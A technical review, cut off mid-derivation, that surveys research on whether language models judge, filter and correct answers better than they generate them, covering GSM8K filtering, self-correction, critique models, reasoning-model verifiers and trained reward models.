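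Testing a model's judgment in only one way may understate its ability. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the correlation between written yes-or-no verdicts and written scores was only 0.18. Filtering the model's answers by multiple choice alone gained 7.5 points, and filtering by written verdicts alone gained 4.0. Keeping only the answers that passed both gained 9.0, so each method evidently caught some errors that the other missed.

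### Exchanging the verifier

A stronger model is a better judge, but it also makes subtler mistakes, so the two effects are mixed when each model judges its own answers. Song and colleagues separated them by letting each model judge the others' answers. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, in points, when they kept only the fifth of answers that the judge rated highest using multiple choice.

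| Qwen-2 generator | Accuracy unfiltered | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B | 76.4% | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | 81.7% | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

Larger verifiers generally raised the same generator's accuracy more, and larger generators generally gained less from verification. The 0.5B verifier broke the second pattern by helping the 1.5B and 7B generators more than it helped itself. When it judged the 72B model, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, or by 3.1 with written scores. When each model judged itself, the gain stayed between 2.4 and 5.3 points because the effects of verifier size and generator size largely cancel out.

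Even with the largest gain in the table, the 0.5B generator reaches only about 51%. The 72B model would score much higher by answering the questions itself, so using a strong model as a verifier can be a poor use of it even when it improves a weak generator a great deal.

### Sudoku and trivia

Sudoku should be easier to check than to solve. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small puzzles on a 4×4 grid and let them reason in writing both when solving and when judging. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its solutions by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points, nearly tripling its accuracy. Filtering raised Llama-3.1 70B from 1.7% to about 7%. The smaller Qwen-2 models and several large models gained nothing. Llama-2 70B solved 0.86% of the puzzles, and filtering removed every correct solution.

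Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku grids. If so, a simple check is easy for a model only after it has learned the procedure in training. Their result fits this explanation, but they didn't examine the training data.

Song and colleagues also tested the models on trivia questions from Natural Questions. They expected no gap because stating a fact and confirming it require the same knowledge. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly, and their gaps ranged from −0.1 to +0.8 points. No model in any family gained a full point, and a few lost one or two. For trivia, the researchers tried only multiple-choice verdicts, which had been erratic on mathematics. Davidson and colleagues dispute that facts have no gap and attribute the result to how well the models'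 training had covered those facts.

### Repeated self-improvement

If filtering improves a model's answers, researchers can train the model on the answers it accepted and repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With multiple-choice verdicts, the 7B model's gap was nearly gone after one round. Part of the early rise in accuracy came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put their answers in the required format.

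If a verifier kept the same true and false positive rates, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, and accuracy would climb towards 100%. But a verifier that always gives the same verdict on an answer has nothing left to remove once the generator produces only answers the verifier accepts. When Song and colleagues had the larger Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer 64 times, the verdicts on most answers hardly varied.

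Training also narrowed the range of answers. Qwen-1.5 7B became more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. The narrowing happened when Qwen-1.5 72B was the judge, but not when Song and colleagues filtered with the true answers. It seems that on some questions the judge accepts a wrong answer and the generator learns to repeat it. A judge that is useful at first may therefore stop helping as the generator learns to produce answers it accepts.

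### Choosing among four samples

Jiang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about an earlier set of models. They showed each of 14 models four of its own answers to a question and asked it to pick the best. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (open-ended tasks, with GPT-4 scoring the answers). The table gives the accuracy of a random pick, followed by the accuracy of the model's choice. The bottom two rows are from a follow-up experiment.

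| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 77.7 → 78.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 36.8 → 37.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 13.3 → 14.4 | 28.7 → 34.5 | 20.1 → 26.1 |
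| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 → 22.1 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 31.3 → 36.1 |

In 53 of the 55 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the choice was not significantly better than a random pick (p > 0.05). It was significantly better only for Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both on TriviaQA. They report 54 of 56, but the total is one too high because they didn't run GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 would have been scoring itself. The note to their results also mistakenly gives the nonsignificant p-values as below 0.05.

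Some of the other p-values for TriviaQA look too high. Llama-2 13B gained 1.4 points, with a reported p of 0.07. Jiang and colleagues list 17,944 questions for this test, so the gain is about 250 extra correct answers. They used McNemar's test, which compares that gain with the number of questions on which exactly one of the two picks was correct. Even if every question had been of that kind, p would be about 0.03, and it would be lower if fewer were. Unless the test used only part of the question set, more of the small gains on TriviaQA are real than the published count suggests.

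Failing to detect a gain doesn't show that there is none. Llama-2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K with a p-value of 0.12, a result compatible with no effect or with a gain as large as many that Song and colleagues measured. The gain is also limited because four answers from the same model are often all right or all wrong.

Some of the losses were failures to follow instructions. On TriviaQA, Llama-2 7B gave an unusable reply 25.8% of the time, and Jiang and colleagues counted each one as picking the worst of the four candidates. When they asked for the chosen answer itself instead of its number, the model's score rose from 20.2% to 29.3%, still below the 37.1% that a random pick would have scored. Llama-2 70B Chat's loss on GSM8K is harder to explain away, because tripling the number of worked examples only reduced it from 5.9 points to 3.9.

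The two FLAN models did better, with gains of four to six points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Their pretraining included filling in missing stretches of text, whereas the other models learned to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may favour producing over judging. The FLAN models also differ from the others in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

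Other models could choose well when the wrong alternatives were more obviously wrong. Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong TriviaQA answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, and multiplied or divided wrong GSM8K answers by 100. The gains rose on both datasets, so the models had evidently struggled because their own errors were plausible.

### Comparisons with people

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that models learn generation more effectively than understanding, the reverse of what usually happens in people. In their selective test, which used 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers and then had to pick the reference answer from a list of options. Crowd workers marked the written answers as acceptable or not. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them, and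 on seven of those, both models did.

In the interrogative test, a model answered questions about something it had just written. GPT-4, for instance, wrote a story in which three people building a house spent years sketching designs, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. People answered such questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed that people would do at least as well on their own writing, but didn't test this.

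The paradox is a claim about how models compare with people. It holds for a task when a model understands clearly less well than we would expect of a person who generates equally well. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, but the person picks the right option 95% of the time and the model 88%. The model is seven points worse than the person at picking, yet still better at picking than at writing. West and colleagues found something similar in their tests on images. The models that matched images to captions were less accurate than people, but more accurate than the image generator Midjourney was at producing a correct image.

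The scores for writing and picking also measure different things. Many replies to a line of dialogue are acceptable, but only one option on the list counts as correct. A question about a story's details tests reading comprehension rather than the ability to judge whether a candidate solves a problem. Scores on the selective test also depend on how obviously wrong the other options are. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate in both cases.

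In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' judgments are consistent with their own answers. In their example, from September 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Some of the tasks asked for deliberately wrong answers as well as right ones, so that a model couldn't score well by approving everything. GPT-4's judgments were consistent with its answers 76% of the time, GPT-3.5's 79%, and those of Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 60%. Guessing would give about 50%.

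A model that gives a wrong answer and then confirms it counts as consistent, so Li and colleagues' separate accuracy scores for Alpaca-30B are more informative. In one task, the model had to change a single number in an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 to make the total 52. It succeeded 44% of the time but judged proposed changes correctly 97% of the time. On general knowledge, it scored 66% at answering and 65% at judging, where guessing would score 50% on the judging test. As in Song and colleagues' results for Qwen-2 72B, judging had a large advantage when solving the problem required search and little or none when it required recall.

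### Difficulty, generator and verifier

Zhou and colleagues tested somewhat newer models and examined the effects of problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength separately. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned and released in 2025 or earlier. They took about 4,400 problems from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem, then judged a selection of every model's answers, half of them correct where possible. They counted a problem as hard if few of the models' answers to it were right.

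As problems became easier, verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and must return one of those two, so the probability is 1/3. As the verifier, GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and therefore rejected a correct answer.

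On hard problems, when the verifier rejected a correct answer, its reasoning contained a mistake in solving the problem 39% of the time. A model that judges answers only by solving the problem itself has to learn to solve first, like the verifier in Kosoy's argument.

This strategy can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, choosing each of the two equally often. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, because they match its own. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues offer this mechanism to explain why some verifiers scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems.

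Verifiers caught wrong answers more often when the generator was weaker, as the earlier example of Qwen2.5-72B showed, but they accepted most correct answers whatever the generator's strength. Filtering therefore helped weak and middling generators the most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, Gemma2-9B trailed by 2.5 points.

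Stronger solvers were generally better verifiers, but how much better depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other two areas extra solving ability brought almost no improvement. On the easiest and hardest problems, and on answers from strong generators, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

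Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models rejected wrong answers more often on easier problems, which the other models did not do consistently. Errors from strong generators were still harder to catch than errors from weak ones.

### Where the results conflict

Song and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found similar gains when they tested the same models on GSM8K, although they are often taken to disagree. Using written scores, Song and colleagues measured gains of 3.4 points for Llama-2 70B and 2.6 for Llama-3 70B. Jiang and colleagues found 2.2 and 1.1. Song and colleagues, who had 128 judged answers per question, treated gains of this size as evidence of self-improvement, while Jiang and colleagues, who had one choice per question, tested whether the gain was distinguishable from zero. Jiang and colleagues also scored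 unusable replies, which made up 13% of Llama-2 70B's choices, as the worst candidate, and this could account for most of the remaining difference.

Their results on factual questions may differ because they presented the candidate answers differently. Llama-2 70B gained 3.2 points on TriviaQA but less than a point on Natural Questions. The two datasets contain different questions, but the model also saw one answer at a time on Natural Questions, while on TriviaQA it saw four of its own answers together and could choose the most common one. That would raise accuracy even if the model couldn't recognise the correct answer, so a gain from choosing among samples is weaker evidence of a separate evaluator than a gain from judging answers one by one.

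Other differences come from the models. On the same Sudoku test, Llama-3 70B solved 1.6% of the puzzles and Llama-3.1 70B solved 1.7%. Filtering roughly halved Llama-3's accuracy and roughly quadrupled Llama-3.1's. Two models of the same size can therefore be about equally poor at solving a kind of problem while only one of them has learned to check it.

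## Whether models can find their own mistakes

Filtering only requires judging each answer. A model that corrects its own work must also replace what it rejects, and it usually has to find the mistake first. A model may recognise a mistake it failed to avoid, partly because it writes from left to right and can't go back to change an early mistake, but sees the finished text when it reviews. If the mistake comes from something the model never learned, though, the model is likely to repeat it during the review.

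### One model that answers, judges and criticises

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned five pretrained language models of different strengths to answer questions, to say whether an answer has a flaw, and to write a critique that names the flaw. They trained each model on all the tasks together, so it could use what it learned from answering when it wrote critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

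Saunders and colleagues put the three abilities on one scale by measuring how much each one improved the choice between two answers. The score for generation was the quality of a single answer. For discrimination, they kept whichever of two answers the model considered less likely to have a flaw. For critique, the model criticised both answers, people judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and they kept the answer with the milder criticism. On four artificial tasks with known solutions, a program judged the criticisms instead of people.

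Choosing answers by discrimination or critique gave better results than taking a single sample, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. Discrimination worked better on summaries and on 3-SAT, where a critique had to name a failing clause, while critique worked better on reading comprehension and on six-digit addition, where it had to name a wrong digit.

Critique has an advantage in this comparison because someone checks it, so a model can suggest a flaw it is unsure about and the suggestion will be discarded if it is wrong. Discrimination has the advantage that a model can judge an answer to be poor without finding the flaw. On summaries, discrimination's advantage over critique stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. It may have shrunk with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but it tended to grow on reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues therefore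 found no clear sign that critique was catching up, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques.

They also mention a less interesting explanation. People wrote some of the training answers, and a model may have learned to recognise a careless writer's style. That would improve its verdicts without helping it identify specific flaws. The difference matters for search, which needs only a score. A score that tracks errors would remain useful as the search finds new candidates, whereas one that tracks style would favour candidates that merely look careful.

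Larger models' answers were harder to fault. People found no flaws in over 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Even so, the larger models wrote helpful critiques for a greater share of their own flawed answers. They could also improve their summaries by revising them, which the small models couldn't.

The human judgments behind these results were far from perfect. On longer passages, people found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could see its critiques. They found deliberately planted flaws 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The models were trained on thousands of human critiques, so the study shows that one network can have all three abilities, but not that a network acquires them without such training.

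### Self-correction without outside help

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their answers just by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains depended on researchers using the correct answer, which wouldn't normally be available, to decide when to stop revising. This prevented a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this help. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, up to twice. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

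| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | not run | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | GSM8K | 62.0 | not run | 36.5 |

Even the gains with outside help are weak evidence of the models' judgment. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with up to two different random guesses from the other four, it would have corrected half of its mistakes and reached 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved with that help.

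The losses without help are real, but self-correction is a demanding test for a model that is usually right. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, b the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and a the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)·b − p·a.

GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K questions right at the first attempt, which left nine mistakes to fix. To improve its accuracy by revising, it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. Filtering helps as long as the model accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A model can therefore be a useful filter and still lose accuracy when it revises, so these results are compatible with the gains Song and colleagues measured.

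The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point with the second prompt, or one question in 200. Some of the drop may occur because a request for review acts as a hint that the answer was wrong.

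Huang and colleagues traced other reported gains to unfair comparisons. One method had raised a model's score on a constrained writing test from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its revision prompt contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When the first prompt included those instructions, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Having three copies of a model debate also helped on GSM8K, but with nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% and a majority vote reached 88.2%.

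In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a short program can check. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Finding the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) for 3, 3, 8 and 8 takes some searching, but checking it takes only three operations. The other problems were colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

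This loop made the results worse in almost every domain, and more rounds made them worse still. GPT-4 often rejected valid solutions. When a program judged the solutions instead, performance improved substantially in every domain, and the amount of detail the program gave about each error made little difference. Stechly and colleagues kept most of the gain even when they dropped the feedback and sent the original prompt again until the program accepted a solution. GPT-4 could therefore produce more correct solutions than it delivered when judging its own work, but it couldn't reliably tell which solutions were correct.

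GPT-4's attempts in this loop weren't independent. Each followed a list of rejected solutions, some of them valid, which may have steered it away from correct ones. If the attempts had been independent, false rejections alone wouldn't have brought accuracy below its starting level, given enough draws. Stechly and colleagues suspect that complexity theory has little bearing on models that mostly retrieve patterns from their training data. Their results fit that view, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 hadn't learned to do these particular checks reliably.

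### Finding the error and repairing it

Self-correction can fail because a model doesn't find its mistake or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these separately. They collected models' step-by-step solutions that contained logical mistakes and asked several leading models to find the mistakes. The models generally struggled, even when the mistakes were objective and unambiguous. They then gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it go back to that point, which improved results on all five of their reasoning tasks.

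Giving a model the location of a mistake also tells it that there is one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from leaving correct solutions alone, as in Huang and colleagues' runs with outside help. Both experiments still suggest that the weak step is judging whether a solution is correct.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested models on students' incorrect solutions and found that the models had trouble locating the error even when given a correct solution. Not knowing the right answer therefore can't be the only reason models miss mistakes. Comparing two solutions line by line seems to be a separate skill, particularly when the student used a different method from the reference solution.

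### What changed with reasoning models

Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which has made them much better at finding errors. The best evidence comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They failed any step that contained a mistake, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier mistake, and passed 58% of them.

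Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to judge the steps. For each model they report the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, and the harmonic mean of the same two shares. The shares given here are calculated from those two figures. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only 14% of wrong ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in the same month, accepted 95% and rejected 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 88% and rejected 79%. Keeping only the steps a model accepted would multiply the odds that a step is correct by about 1.1 for GPT-4.1, 2.5 for o3 and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 87%.

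GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in more than their reasoning, but the same model also judged better when it reasoned for longer. Increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised the harmonic mean from 61% to 75% for the open model gpt-oss-120B and from 60% to 71% for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Voting over as many as 16 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement, evidently because the verdicts shared the same errors.

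Locating the first error remained harder than judging steps. When asked directly for the first error, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 52%. These rose to 77% and 66% when the models judged every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first rejected step as the answer.

The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own solutions and one another's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often, though its rates varied less. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly everything, regardless of which model wrote it. All three found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Gemini rejected its own wrong steps less often than the other models'. It may have been lenient towards its own work, or its errors may have been subtle, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching them.

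Pandit and colleagues also conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, because on nearly every problem a model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this comparison favours judging. A model that accepts every step agrees with the graders on exactly the steps it got right, so its judging score equals its solving score even though it has exercised no judgment. Rejecting a few of the wrong steps is then enough to make the judging score higher. The grading rule also raises the judging score, because a model that spots one early mistake can reject all the steps that depend on it.

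### Whose errors a model accepts

A test of whether a model is lenient towards its own errors must account for how lenient it is in general and how subtle its errors are. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. All six models judged each of 20,394 wrong answers without being told who had written it. The paper then estimated how much more likely a model was to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, using a statistical model that accounted for each judge's general leniency and the general subtlety of each writer's errors.

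All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of acceptance are the probability that a model accepts an answer divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises them to 3.48, so the model would accept 78% of its own wrong answers. An odds ratio of 8.53 would raise the rate to 93%. The acceptance rate therefore grows by much less than the odds ratio might suggest.

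Part of this is a general preference for their own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often. The difference of 7.1 points is how much worse they were at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own, and it lowers balanced accuracy by about 3.5 points. This loss varied widely between models. MedGemma, the model with the odds ratio of 8.53, showed no sign of it, because it favoured its own correct answers as much as its own wrong ones.

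The models were also poor judges to begin with, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers on average, with a balanced accuracy of only about 56%. Jin and colleagues found that models accepted their own wrong answers much less often on a sample of everyday images, so the figures from medical images are a poor guide to how often models miss their own errors elsewhere.

To test whether seeing a proposed answer sways the judge, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it, and it found the correct answer only about 8% of the time. So the error usually came back even when the model had no proposed answer to agree with. Jin and colleagues don't claim to know why, but a gap in the model's knowledge would have this effect.

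For example, doctors usually view a chest X-ray as if they were facing the patient, so the left side of the image shows the patient's right lung. A model that hasn't learned this convention will place a shadow in the wrong lung. When it checks its answer, it will apply the same mistaken rule and accept the answer. It can still notice when another model mistakes the shadow for a broken rib.

A verifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges its own answers. Suppose a model accepts 90% of correct answers, whoever wrote them, and rejects 80% of other models' wrong answers. Of its own wrong answers, 70% come from gaps in its knowledge, and it rejects 10% of those. The rest are slips, and it rejects 80% of them. It therefore rejects only 31% of its own wrong answers. If half of the answers are correct before filtering, the results for other models' answers and for its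 own compare as follows.

| Answers judged | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| Its own | 31% | 60.5% | 57% |

A search inside a network would be in the second position if the evaluator relied on the same knowledge as whatever proposed the candidates.

Repeated review can lower accuracy. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer, judge and revise over five turns, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. If the first answer was wrong, the models ended up accepting a wrong answer 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, and ended up with a correct one at most 6% of the time.

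### How the same model can still check usefully

A model can catch more of its own errors if it checks its answer by answering a different question. Jin and colleagues built a procedure in which the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If one answer is "fracture" and the other "no fracture", the new question might be whether the edge of the bone is continuous. A fresh copy of the model looks at the image and answers only that question. The procedure then selects the answer that this observation supports, without using information about which answer came first. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40% and raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 61%. Accuracy stayed at 41% over five turns of revision, so the procedure prevented the decline but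 didn't improve accuracy.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) argues more broadly that a model can usefully check its own work, and gives four reasons. Several attempts at a task reveal alternatives that no single attempt considered. A checker can concentrate on one claim at a time. It can get evidence that the attempts lacked by looking things up or redoing calculations. It can also follow instructions about how such work usually goes wrong.

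Zhang and colleagues tested this on office tasks such as writing reports, building spreadsheets and editing code, using Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model made ten attempts at every task. The same model then compared the attempts in two separate sessions, with access to the source files. In one session it checked claims on which the attempts disagreed, and in the other it looked for errors in claims they shared. In their example, two of three attempts report a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and the third as 120 million. In the first session, the model finds that the lower figure comes from a draft that a final report has replaced. In the second, it finds that the amounts are in euros, which all three attempts had missed.

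The table shows average scores over five benchmarks. The last row is the score from always picking the best of the ten attempts.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads the attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Model picks one with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
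| Best attempt every time | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Reading the attempts gained almost nothing. Access to the files gained about two points, and the full procedure gained about four, a little under a third of what perfect selection would have gained. The improvement therefore came more from new evidence and how the search for it was directed than from a second opinion from the same model.

Choosing among a model's attempts does little to correct errors that all the attempts share. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims in Claude's attempts at one benchmark. Where all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Where they disagreed, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time, so a checker could improve on the most common value by picking a correct one. Choosing among attempts with VeriHarness raised the score by 6.1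 points on tasks where the attempts gave different answers, but by only 0.6 points where they all gave the same one.

In about 70% of the cases where the checker left a shared error uncorrected, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, while the error lay in a later step. Outside instructions could help with this. The results in the table relied on a list of checks written by people. In another experiment, Claude wrote its own list after seeing how the benchmark's grader had marked its failures on practice tasks. Starting with no list, it gained 11.0 points on new tasks from one benchmark and 5.7 on another. The lists it wrote for both benchmarks included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched earlier attempts.

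## Verifiers trained on the same data as generators

A model that judges well when prompted learned to do so from text that nobody had sorted into examples of solving and examples of judging. A cleaner comparison is to train a generator and a verifier on the same fixed dataset. If judging is easier to learn, the verifier should become useful with less data than the generator needs.

### School problems with an answer key

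Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released the GSM8K problems and used the 7,500 training problems in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning. A GPT-3 model learned to continue each problem with its human-written solution, going through the data 20 times, and then gave one answer to each test problem. The second way had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the same solutions, going through them only twice.
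2. Sample 100 solutions to every training problem and mark each one correct if its final answer matches the key.
3. Train a second model to predict the marks on these 750,000 or so solutions.

At test time the generator produced 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. The generator's training was short because training it further made its samples too similar. With longer training, the accuracy of its single best guess kept rising, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 fell.

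On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Marking the samples as correct or incorrect required no human input beyond the generator's training data, which already included the answers. But writing and scoring 100 solutions with the 6B models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the 175B model. The comparison also doesn't include a generator trained further on the samples marked correct.

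With small training sets, verification didn't help. The 6B models also needed more training problems than the 175B models before verification overtook fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues think that a verifier trained on little data memorizes the answers instead of learning to recognize correct reasoning. If every correct sample for a problem about cookies ends in 6, the verifier can most easily predict the correctness labels by memorizing that the answer is 6, which doesn't help it judge solutions to new problems.

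This result is direct evidence against the idea that a model learns to verify first, but it is weaker than it looks. The verifier chose among samples drawn with some randomness from a lightly trained generator, while the baseline was trained for ten times as many passes through the data and generated its answers without randomness. A verifier could choose much better than chance and still not make up that difference. Both models also started from GPT-3, so the experiment measures how much more data each ability needed after pretraining.

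*TinyGSM* (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter generator on synthetic problems and solutions from GPT-3.5-turbo, which raised the generator's accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a separate verifier, trained on the roughly 7,000 human-written GSM8K training questions, raised accuracy above 80% and closed the gap to GPT-3.5-turbo. A few thousand human-written problems were therefore enough to train a useful verifier, at least when the generator had already learned from other data.

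Some of what a verifier learns may be shallow. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that verifiers often relied on coarse signs of a good solution. Such signs can become unreliable when the verifier chooses among many solutions. With the 6B models, accuracy rose until the verifier had 400 solutions to choose from and then fell, presumably because larger samples included more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Taking a vote among the top-scoring solutions helped, and with 3,200 samples it worked best to include about 30 of them.

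### Why a separate reward model should gain nothing

Developers often train chat models in two stages. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce high-reward answers. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the same pairs without a separate reward model. The two-stage method usually works better, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The advantage is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and answers sampled from the policy add none.

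They first proved that under ideal conditions the two methods give the same policy. Write π(y) for the probability that a policy gives to a complete answer y. Both methods assume that people prefer y to z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

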